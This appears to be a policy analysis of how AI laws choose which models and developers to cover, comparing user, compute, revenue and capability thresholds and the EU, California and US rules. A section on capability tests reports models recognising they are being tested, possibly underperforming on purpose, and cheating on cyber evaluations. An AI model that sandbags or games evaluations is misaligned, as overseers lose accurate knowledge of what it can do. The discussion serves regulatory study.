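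SB 942 partly avoids counting these people. A covered company that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the system's ability to mark its output. The requirement therefore reaches companies of any size that use the licensed system in their products. This approach works for a built-in technical feature, but it would be harder to apply to a duty such as monitoring users for signs of dependence, which only the company running the product can do.

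### A number that arrives after release

User numbers are available only after release, so they can't trigger duties that apply before it, such as testing a new model for weapons knowledge. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users worldwide within months of its launch in November 2022, according to Lorente and Gardhouse. If a law had imposed extra duties only after a six-month average of user numbers, a designation and a four-month grace period, those duties would not have applied to ChatGPT during that growth.

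Forecasts of user numbers are a weak substitute for actual counts, because a developer can't know whether a product will become popular. A low forecast would be hard to disprove until after release, and one that proved too high would trigger duties for a product that hardly anyone used.

The delay matters less for duties that only make sense once a product has users, such as giving researchers data about its effects. It also matters less when the law counts users of a service instead of users of a model. The DSA's designation applies to ChatGPT search, so it will still apply when OpenAI replaces the model behind it. The AI Act's criteria apply to each model, so a new model in the same product starts with no registered users and may gain millions on its first day.

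The most direct way to stay under a user threshold is to serve fewer people, which reduces harms that grow with exposure but does nothing about a model that one person could use to cause a catastrophe. A company might also try to divide its users among several products, since the DSA counts each service separately. Splitting one service across several websites or apps wouldn't work, because visits to them are counted together. But a company that ran a search assistant, a tutor and a companion on one model could plausibly call them three services, and each might stay below 45 million users while the model reached far more.

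## Capability scores as a trigger

A capability score comes from testing the model itself, so a law that uses one as its trigger can cover a model even if its developer spent little and few people use it. Legislators can turn a score into a trigger in different ways, and their choice determines which models stay covered as the technology improves.

### Absolute, relative and composite triggers

An absolute trigger covers every model that passes a stated test. OpenAI has one in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous abilities. Under the framework, a model reaches the "Critical" cybersecurity level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given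 only a general goal.

A relative trigger covers every model within a set distance of the best one, such as one year. It requires a ranking of models but no description of what makes a model dangerous.

A composite index combines many tests into one number, which a law could compare with a fixed threshold or one that moves with the best score. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year and stood at 166 in September 2026. A moving threshold set one year of progress below the best score would therefore have been about 152. If GPT-5's 150 was the best score a year earlier, the threshold would then have been about 136. GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.5 all scored between those two thresholds, so the moving threshold would have covered them in September 2025 but not a year later. A fixed threshold of 136 would still cover them.

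Those four models are as capable as before. As with compute thresholds, whether that matters depends on the law's purpose. A moving threshold suits a law meant to discover new risks, since these should appear first in the newest models. It does not suit a law aimed at a particular ability, because an attacker can use last year's model.

An index can also hide a specialist. Suppose an index is the plain average of five tests, and the line is 50. A model that scores 95 on biology and 10 on everything else averages 27 and is exempt, while a mediocre chatbot that scores 55 on all five is covered. A law could instead cover any model that passes at least one test, but false alarms then accumulate. If each of k independent tests has a chance a of wrongly flagging a harmless model, the chance that at least one does so is

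1 − (1 − a)^k

With ten tests and a 5% error rate on each, that is 40%.

### High-impact capabilities in the EU

The EU AI Act formally uses capability as the trigger for systemic risk, with compute as a shortcut. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators judge with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. It also counts if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that the model has such capabilities.

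The trigger is relative to other models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the condition as having capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. People can disagree about how many models belong to that group and how close a score has to be to "match" theirs.

Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. It submits its arguments with the notification it must send within two weeks. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that the burden of proof is on the developer. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model remains classified as presenting systemic risks.

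Llama 3.1 405B is the kind of model that might qualify. Meta trained it with almost four times the threshold amount of compute, but its score of 129 on Epoch AI's index was 37 points below the leading model's in September 2026. A developer that released a model with those numbers today would have a good argument, but its case would not be very exceptional, since the number of models above 10^25 FLOP that trail far behind the best is growing as chips get cheaper.

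Orrick points out that the notification may fall due before training is complete. This would make the argument harder, because the developer would have to predict the finished model's abilities from forecasts or tests of unfinished versions.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It might want to do so for a model like Kimi K2.5, which scored about the same as Grok 4 even though Moonshot trained it with little more than half the threshold compute. After a designation, the developer must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission upholds its decision, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

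At 14 points a year, the leading score rises by 7 points while the developer waits six months, nearly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Under a relative definition, a model that matched the best when it was designated could therefore be most of a generation behind before anyone has to reassess it. This probably does little harm, because the developer has already set up its testing and reporting by then.

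The Act does not name a test with a passing score. Its preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, calls for supplementing the compute threshold with benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of capability and risk. The Commission can add these benchmarks without new legislation, but the text consolidated in July 2026 still contains none.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain a similar choice, using 10^23 FLOP to help decide which models are general-purpose. The Commission thought a precise list of capabilities was "not feasible" and wanted conditions that many small companies could check easily. It called compute an "imperfect proxy" and left open using benchmarks later. It still lets capability override compute at this threshold. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if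 its developer used 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even below 10^23 FLOP.

### The June 2026 executive order

The US order of 2 June 2026 is narrower because it concerns only cyber ability. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models and to decide how well a model must perform to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. This is an absolute trigger, although the agencies can presumably change the threshold, since the order requires them to maintain the process.

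A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days.

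The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form" but sees it as this administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. A developer that joins takes on few burdens and may gain some prestige, so it has little reason to fear a high score. That could change if being designated a covered model brought other consequences. Wilson Sonsini considers a covered model a strong candidate for export controls, though the order doesn't mention them.

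### Within a year of the best model

The simplest relative definition uses time. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of general tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The forum compares a model only with released ones, so a company that keeps its best model secret doesn't raise the bar for others. Brundage and colleagues also include systems, meaning a model plus the software and tools around it, which can score higher than the model alone.

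A one-year rule would cover the leading open-weight models regardless of how much compute their developers used. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in the institute's 2025 tests.

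This rule is weak because its coverage depends on the speed of progress. When the best score rises by 14 points a year, the rule covers models up to 14 points behind the leader. If progress slowed to 2 points a year, it would cover only models within 2 points of it and exempt almost all others, though those models would be no safer. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and accept that proxies such as compute and revenue are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Under a relative rule, a developer's legal status depends partly on what its rivals released a year earlier.

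The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, to write a "dynamic definition" in consultation with industry and update it regularly. The definition would depend on the capabilities behind the risks that frontier AI laws address, such as mass-casualty weapons, rather than on general performance. A single federal definition would also keep legal definitions from diverging.

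The proposal does not name any tests, and administrative law would make it hard to keep any tests it did name current. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, explain that a federal regulation that adopts an outside technical standard must name a specific version of it. Updating the regulation usually requires another round of notice and comment, which takes six months to more than four years. The Department of Transportation's average is a year and a half, during which the best score on Epoch AI's index would rise by about 21 points.

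Congress can avoid this delay by prescribing a faster procedure, or by adopting the standard and its future versions in the statute, as it did when it defined "drug" by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia. Van Arsdale and Frazier also see a precedent for relative definitions in generic medicines, which get a lighter review if they are similar enough to an approved drug. For frontier AI, similarity to a model with known dangerous abilities would instead bring closer scrutiny.

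### What a good test can separate

The best argument for capability scores is that they measure danger more directly than any input does. If a legislature is worried about cyberattacks, testers can check whether a model can attack a network. Tests also capture the effects of better algorithms, distillation and longer reasoning, which a count of training compute largely misses.

Testers also don't need the developer's accounts or chip records. They can download an open-weight model and examine it without the developer's help, wherever the company is based. This matters most for Chinese developers, whose spending and compute are hard for foreign officials to verify. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which they found was behind the leading closed US models on cyber ability.

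The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into, are the clearest recent example of a test that separates successive models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control of a small company's network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

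OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished it in six of ten attempts.

The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave any route open. On 1 December 2026, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

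| Model | Range | Full solves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None in 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found the same jump when it compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the "Elite" category. Two organizations using different tests both found the newer model much stronger, which should give a regulator more confidence than either result alone.

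The Zero Energy result needs some qualification because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. If a legal duty had depended on the result, OpenAI could reasonably have demanded a new test.

Small samples are another problem near a threshold. Two equally good models would still differ by three or more solves in ten runs each about a quarter of the time, so Mythos Preview's improvement on The Last Ones could be partly luck. Suppose a law covered any model that solved a range in at least half of ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 40% would be covered 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would be missed 17% of the time. With a hundred runs, those errors fall to about 3% and 2%. Thesis9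 puts the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at around $50, so a regulator could afford a hundred.

### What a score depends on

Tests become too easy as models improve. The institute expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This is a serious problem for a relative trigger, because a test that every leading model passes can't rank them. It matters less for an absolute trigger, because if a model that can take over a company's network deserves scrutiny, it still does when ten other models can do the same.

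Contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions or answers during training, affects both. SWE-bench Verified was for years a standard test of whether models can fix real software bugs. Epoch AI reports that in February 2026 OpenAI declared the test no longer useful, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the answer checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

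These two faults push scores in opposite directions. If a model has memorized a fraction m of the answers and can solve a fraction p of the rest, its score is

m + (1 − m) × p

A model that has memorized 20% of a test's answers and can solve half of the remaining questions scores 60%. A law with a 55% threshold would cover that model even though its real ability is below the threshold. Faulty answer-checking lowers scores, which could exempt a model that ought to be covered.

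How much compute a model may use during the test matters even more. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by around 25%. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

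The institute also estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80% chance of success. For the best models on cyber tasks, that length was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, a sevenfold difference, or 2.8 doublings. The institute had found that the length doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, and the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger one. The choice of budget therefore changes the result by the equivalent of 8 to 13 months of progress, about the full span of a one-year definition of the frontier.

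Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do, so a test with a small fixed budget understates their ability by more each year. The effect varies by subject. On a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI abilities, argues that a raw score is fine when extra spending barely changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to account for spending. A law with an absolute trigger could account for it by requiring testers to raise the budget until the model passes or its score stops rising.

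The tools a model uses also affect its scores, and they change after release. The institute has noted since 2024 that new agent frameworks, which help a model carry out long tasks, can bring out new abilities in a model already on the market. So can connecting the model to a search engine or training it further on one subject. A model that fails a test in March might pass the same test in September with better software. A law that relies on test results therefore needs to require retesting and specify which changes trigger it.

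A model may behave differently in a test than in use. An AI agent that the institute placed in a closed test environment worked out the name of the organization testing it. A model that recognizes a test could in principle underperform in it, and the institute has tried ten methods for detecting underperformance. Scores can also be too high, because models sometimes cheat by reaching the goal without demonstrating the skill being tested. The institute found such cheating in all of its cyber evaluations in 2026. Testers can correct for some of this by reading the records of each run, but the score then depends partly on their judgement.

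Even a perfect test can't measure the finished model until training ends, which is too late to trigger a duty to protect the weights during training. Testing unfinished versions helps, and the executive order allows for it by letting developers ask about models under development. But an early version may score well below the finished model, particularly if the developer adds reinforcement learning at the end.

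### When a high score brings duties

Developers usually want high scores because high scores attract customers and investors, so they have reason to test with large token budgets and the best available tools, and to be careless about contamination. Once a high score brings audits and reporting duties, a developer near the threshold has the opposite incentive. It might lower the score by using fewer tokens, weaker tools or an early version of the model, without reducing what a determined user could later do with the model.

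Suppose that duties begin at a score of 65, and that a model scores 52 with 1 million tokens per task, 61 with 10 million and 68 with 50 million. A developer could report 68 to impress customers or 61 to avoid the duties, and either score would be accurate. A law could limit such avoidance by counting the highest score that a developer gives to anyone, including customers and investors.

That remedy works best for abilities that sell. A company can't market a model as an excellent programmer while telling the regulator that it programs badly, so a threshold on general ability is fairly hard to game. But companies don't advertise a model's ability to help make nerve agents, so a low score on that test doesn't hurt sales. This makes the tests that measure dangerous abilities most directly the easiest to fail on purpose.

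Cyber ability falls between these cases. According to The Decoder, the AI Security Institute sees it increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A model that programs very well but scores poorly on cyber tests would look suspicious, and an official could ask for an explanation.

Safeguards complicate the comparison because a model that refuses to help with an attack fails the test, even if it could have helped. Refusals protect against misuse when the model runs only on the developer's computers and users can't get around them. They offer much less protection when the model can be downloaded, because users can train them away. Testing with safeguards disabled, as the institute did, avoids this problem. The score then measures what the model can do, and the law's duties can address how well the developer controls it.

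Some ways of lowering a score make a model safer, such as removing dangerous material from its training data. The institute assessed this method for open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective and selective, though further training by users might undo it. Testers of a downloadable model should therefore also test versions they have trained further.

### A secret threshold

The June 2026 order keeps the test secret to prevent gaming. The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Constantin (*The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access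 to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). By early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticized the framework (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026).

The fairness objection is that people should be able to find out what the law requires of them. Wilson Sonsini points out that the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", sets no deadline for the government's answer, and provides for sharing results with developers only "as appropriate". A developer that disagrees with a designation has little basis for contesting it, because it knows neither the standard nor the evidence. In the EU, a developer knows the legal definition, can submit arguments and can later ask for a new decision, although it also has no passing score to aim for.

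One reply is that secrecy limits gaming, because a developer can't train its model to pass or fail questions it doesn't know. Brundage and colleagues, who generally favor openness, agree that auditors should keep some methods private because publishing them could spoil future tests. There may be another reason to keep cyber tests secret if they contain details that would help attackers.

This reply justifies hiding the test questions, but not the other terms of the test. Students sitting an exam know the syllabus and the pass mark without seeing the paper in advance. The government could similarly publish the kinds of ability it tests, the budget it allows and the result that makes a model "covered", and keep only the test networks classified. Developers would then know how far a model had to underperform to avoid being covered, which is a drawback, but a smaller one if the developer doesn't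 run the test.

The other reply is that government testers can run the tests themselves, choosing the budget and tools and deciding whether to switch off safeguards. This removes most of the opportunities described above. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a public platform in July 2026 that will grade models on data only the institute holds. This shows that a government body can keep its questions private without making the whole process secret.

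Government testers can also make mistakes, and secrecy makes these harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The setup error in the Zero Energy test became public, but if a similar error occurred in a classified test, the developer of the affected model might never learn of it.

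The federation proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and staff who work with the agencies concerned, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Officials would still make the final decision. This would answer the objection about errors but add some delay, and developers would still not know where the threshold was. That is tolerable while participation is voluntary. If a designation brought binding duties or export controls, developers would have a much stronger claim to see the standard and contest the result.

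Wider use of capability triggers would also require many more testers. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialized non-profits and government-backed institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of frontier AI. Those staff could perhaps examine a few dozen models a year thoroughly, but not every new model. A law that relied on tests would therefore need a less labor-intensive way to decide which models to test first.

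## Combining metrics and keeping them up to date

A law can combine trigger metrics in four common ways. It can use an easily measured metric to choose which models to test, bind only developers that cross every threshold ("and"), bind those that cross any one of them ("or"), or attach heavier duties to higher thresholds (tiers).

### "And" and "or"

Joining two tests with "and" reduces over-inclusion but increases under-inclusion, and joining them with "or" does the reverse. Suppose a compute test misses 30% of dangerous developers and wrongly covers 20% of harmless ones, while a financial test misses 20% and wrongly covers 50%. If the two tests err independently, the combined tests have the following error rates.

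| Rule | Dangerous developers missed | Harmless developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 30% | 20% |
| Finances alone | 20% | 50% |
| Compute and finances | 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44% | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% |
| Compute or finances | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% | 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% |

In practice the errors overlap. A small company that distills a dangerous model has low compute and low revenue for the same reason, so both thresholds miss it. If the compute threshold misses every dangerous developer that the financial threshold misses, the "or" rule still misses 20%, no better than finances alone. Two metrics are worth joining with "or" when they fail for different reasons. Compute and capability scores are a good pair because an honestly run capability test would still catch a dangerous model that was trained efficiently enough to fall below the compute threshold.

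American bills mostly join metrics with "and", so a developer must meet every threshold to be covered. The June 2026 House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act went furthest. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* explains that even an ordinary "frontier developer" needed more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with billions in investment and no sales would have had none of the draft's frontier duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists this revenue floor among the draft's departures from the state laws. The bill introduced in July dropped the floor for basic duties but kept one of $50 million for the next tier up.

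South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires a foreign company without an office in the country to appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three thresholds: 1 trillion won in annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of a million Korean users a day. The rule can therefore cover a popular chatbot that earns nothing as well as a profitable business service with few users. Including too many companies does little harm here because appointing a representative costs little. For its more demanding safety duties, the Act relies on a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

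According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an early version of California's SB 1047 applied its main duties to any model that was either trained with more than 10^26 operations or expected to match what such models could do in 2024. The second condition was meant to account for better algorithms. Because it fixed the comparison at 2024, it would have covered more models every year, including many that were no longer near the frontier.

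Some rules join their conditions with both "and" and "or", so the grouping matters. Anthropic's June 2026 test requires enough compute and either enough AI revenue or enough spending on AI research. Grouping the same three conditions as "enough compute and spending, or enough revenue" would make the rule cover a company that had never trained a model but sold $600 million of AI services.

### Tiers and filters

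Tiers lower the cost of each mistake, though not the number of mistakes, by giving doubtful cases only the light duties. In the earlier example of ten developers, where a report is cheap and an audit is costly, using one compute threshold for both duties leads to a total loss of $15.3 million at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, $18.2 million at 10^26 and $16 million at 3 × 10^26. Requiring reports from the lowest threshold and audits only from the highest cuts the loss to $12.3 million.

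A filter followed by testing works like "and", except that testers only have to examine the models that pass the filter. In the same example, covering every developer with a test score above 60 caught all four dangerous developers and one harmless one. Testing only the seven developers above 5 × 10^25 FLOP gives the same result. Raising the filter to 10^26 FLOP saves two more tests but misses developer F, whose distilled model is dangerous. The filter therefore has to be well below the level at which legislators expect danger. The $7 million that better targeting saves on audits would justify spending $1 million per test on seven tests, rather than $700,000 per test on ten.

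This is the only use of training compute that Bommasani and colleagues accept in the California report. LawAI, the legal research group that published Pistillo and colleagues' article, was more enthusiastic in its comments on the draft, calling compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and capability evaluations a promising complement. It also recommended pairing compute with exemptions, tiers and multiple definitions.

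The value of a filter depends on who tests the model afterward. Under the early version of SB 1047, a developer that crossed the threshold could claim a "limited duty exemption" by deciding for itself that its model could not cause massive harm and sending its reasoning to a new state office. The EU's rebuttable presumption is stricter, since the Commission decides whether the developer's arguments are good enough. Neither procedure guarantees that anyone outside the company will test the model.

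A capability trigger is hard to apply without a filter. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the federal government mandatory access to covered frontier models, and King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the bill defines them by capability instead of a fixed amount of compute. The definition includes systems that combine several models, so it could cover two models that are dangerous only together. But officials would need access to find out whether a model has the listed capabilities, and they would have a right to that access only if it does. Unless developers volunteer their models, officials would need an easily observed quantity to decide which ones to examine.

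### Six developers under six rules

The differences between these designs are easier to see with particular companies. The six developers below are invented.

| Developer | Largest training run (FLOP) | AI revenue per year | AI research spending per year | Monthly EU users | Months behind the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | 8 × 10^26 | $12 billion | $15 billion | 150 million | 0 |
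| Laboratory without sales | 3 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | None | 3 |
| Foreign open-weight developer | 9 × 10^24 | $200 million | $300 million | 3 million known | 6 |
| Small distiller | 2 × 10^24 | $20 million | $40 million | 500,000 | 11 |
| Chatbot company | None; it licenses a model | $900 million | $100 million | 60 million | No model of its own |
| Conglomerate | 2 × 10^25 | $300 million | $600 million | 5 million | 20 |

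The conglomerate also earns $80 billion a year from other businesses. Suppose the first four developers have models that could contribute to a catastrophe and the conglomerate does not.

Four of the six rules are real laws or proposals: the EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk, California's SB 53, the July text of the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic's June test. The other two are invented. One applies the Digital Services Act's figure of 45 million EU users to any AI service, and the other covers the developer of any model less than a year behind the best model.

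| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's test | 45 million users | Within a year of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Yes | Full duties | Top tier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory without sales | Not before release in the EU | Basic duties | Basic duties | Yes | No | Yes |
| Foreign open-weight developer | Only if designated | No | No | No | No | Yes |
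| Small distiller | Only if designated | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chatbot company | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Conglomerate | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption | No | No | No | No | No |

Every rule covers the large laboratory. If all dangerous models came from companies like it, the choice of metric would hardly matter.

The laboratory without sales exceeds the compute thresholds in both American rules, but their revenue conditions exempt it from the heavier duties. Anthropic's test covers the laboratory because a developer can meet it through heavy spending instead of revenue.

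Whatever metric the EU uses, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply only to companies that put a model on the EU market, and the Act excludes research and development before that point. A laboratory in California that uses its model only for its own research could train far above 10^25 FLOP without taking on those duties.

The foreign open-weight developer is below every compute threshold, though only narrowly below the EU's and Anthropic's. With 11% more training compute, it would pass 10^25 FLOP and the EU presumption would apply, but Anthropic's test would still exempt it because it earns and spends too little. Lowering Anthropic's compute threshold would not change that. The user rule doesn't cover the developer because nobody can count the people who run downloaded copies.

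The small distiller is also exempt on compute, by a wider margin. To address distillation, Anthropic would require covered developers to monitor for attempts to extract their own models' abilities, and would create channels for reporting those attempts to the government and to each other. This could stop a company from copying a closed model without permission, but it wouldn't affect one that learns from an open-weight model, because the original developer never sees that model's outputs.

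The chatbot company trains no models, so none of the rules about models covers it, even though its AI revenue is well above $500 million. This may be acceptable for catastrophic risk, provided that the rules cover the supplier that licenses the model to it. The gap is more serious for emotional dependence, which the supplier can't easily monitor. Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI includes systems as well as models, so a capability rule that used it might cover the chatbot.

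The conglomerate is the only clear case where one of the four real rules covers a company it shouldn't, if the aim is to address catastrophic risk. Only the EU's rule covers it, and the company would have a good argument for rebutting the presumption because its model is 20 months behind the best. Anthropic's test could also cover it, because the June framework doesn't define AI research. If the company spends another $700 million a year on factory robots and sales forecasting, and officials count that as AI research, its total rises to $1.3 billion and it is covered.

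The one-year capability rule covers the four dangerous developers and neither of the others, but this result depends on the example providing every developer's distance from the frontier. Outsiders couldn't measure that distance for the laboratory without sales, because they have no access to its unreleased model. The distiller would also leave the rule's scope two months later if it released nothing new, even though its dangerous model would still be in use.

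A compute filter makes the capability rule more practical. If testers examined only developers with a model above 10^24 FLOP, they would test five of the six and cover the right four. With a filter at 10^25, they would test only three and miss the open-weight developer and the distiller. In reality, far more models lie between 10^24 and 10^25 than this example suggests, so the lower filter would require many more testers.

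### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

The level of the compute threshold became a subject of public argument in October 2026, when *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

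Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had posted a letter that day setting out five kinds of safety regulation he favors. According to *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026), Sacks argued that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so the rules would reach developers of much less capable systems. He also argued that large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, which would give them an advantage.

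His figure for the leading models is plausible, though the largest run known to Epoch AI in September was about half that size. His argument about cost also holds if compute is the only test. At October's rental price, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million, which many start-ups could raise. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, the same run will cost less than $3 million in five years.

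He is less convincing when he treats a hundredfold gap in compute as a sign that the models pose little danger. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than 10^25 FLOP, and the model scores 18 points below the September leader on Epoch AI's index, a lag of about 15 months at the recent rate of progress. A frontier model from 15 months ago can still do harm, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt many models with similar capabilities.

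The financial condition in Anthropic's June framework is the obvious reply to his point about small firms, since no ordinary start-up would meet it. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, written before the dispute, described the combined threshold as capturing only a small number of firms.

This reply works only if the October draft contains the same condition, and the public evidence for that is indirect. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, calling the draft a "translation" of the framework's ideas into legislative language. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" the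 framework. Both statements suggest that the draft includes the financial condition. But Cimino also said that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, and neither statement mentions the coverage test.

The press paid the most attention to a different set of thresholds. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the levels of death and damage at which the government could block a model. Sacks's complaint was about which developers have duties, and those levels don't determine that.

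Sacks's word "eventually" is partly justified even with the financial condition. A software company with $50 million a year in AI revenue, growing 60% annually, would pass $500 million in about five years. By then a training run of 10^25 FLOP would be a minor expense, so the compute condition would exclude almost no one. The company would face full frontier duties with a model that might be far behind the best. Adjusting the $500 million threshold for inflation would delay this by only a few months.

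Who the framework covers also depends on what it means to "develop" a model. The framework doesn't settle whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model must count the compute someone else used to train it. If it must, a large software company could cross the threshold by adapting Llama 3.1 405B for its own customers. Counting only the company's own training, or adopting something like the EU's one-third rule, would resolve most of this concern.

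The financial condition therefore protects the small firms Sacks emphasized, but not the mid-sized and large companies that will use more AI every year. Raising the compute threshold could exempt some of those companies later, if someone had the power to raise it.

### Who can move a threshold

All the main instruments provide for some way of revising the threshold, but they give the power to different people.

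| Instrument | Who reviews the threshold | Who can change it | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down |
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology, every year | The legislature | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The same official, by rule | Up only |
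| Anthropic's June framework | A government agency, at least once a year | Not settled | Not stated |

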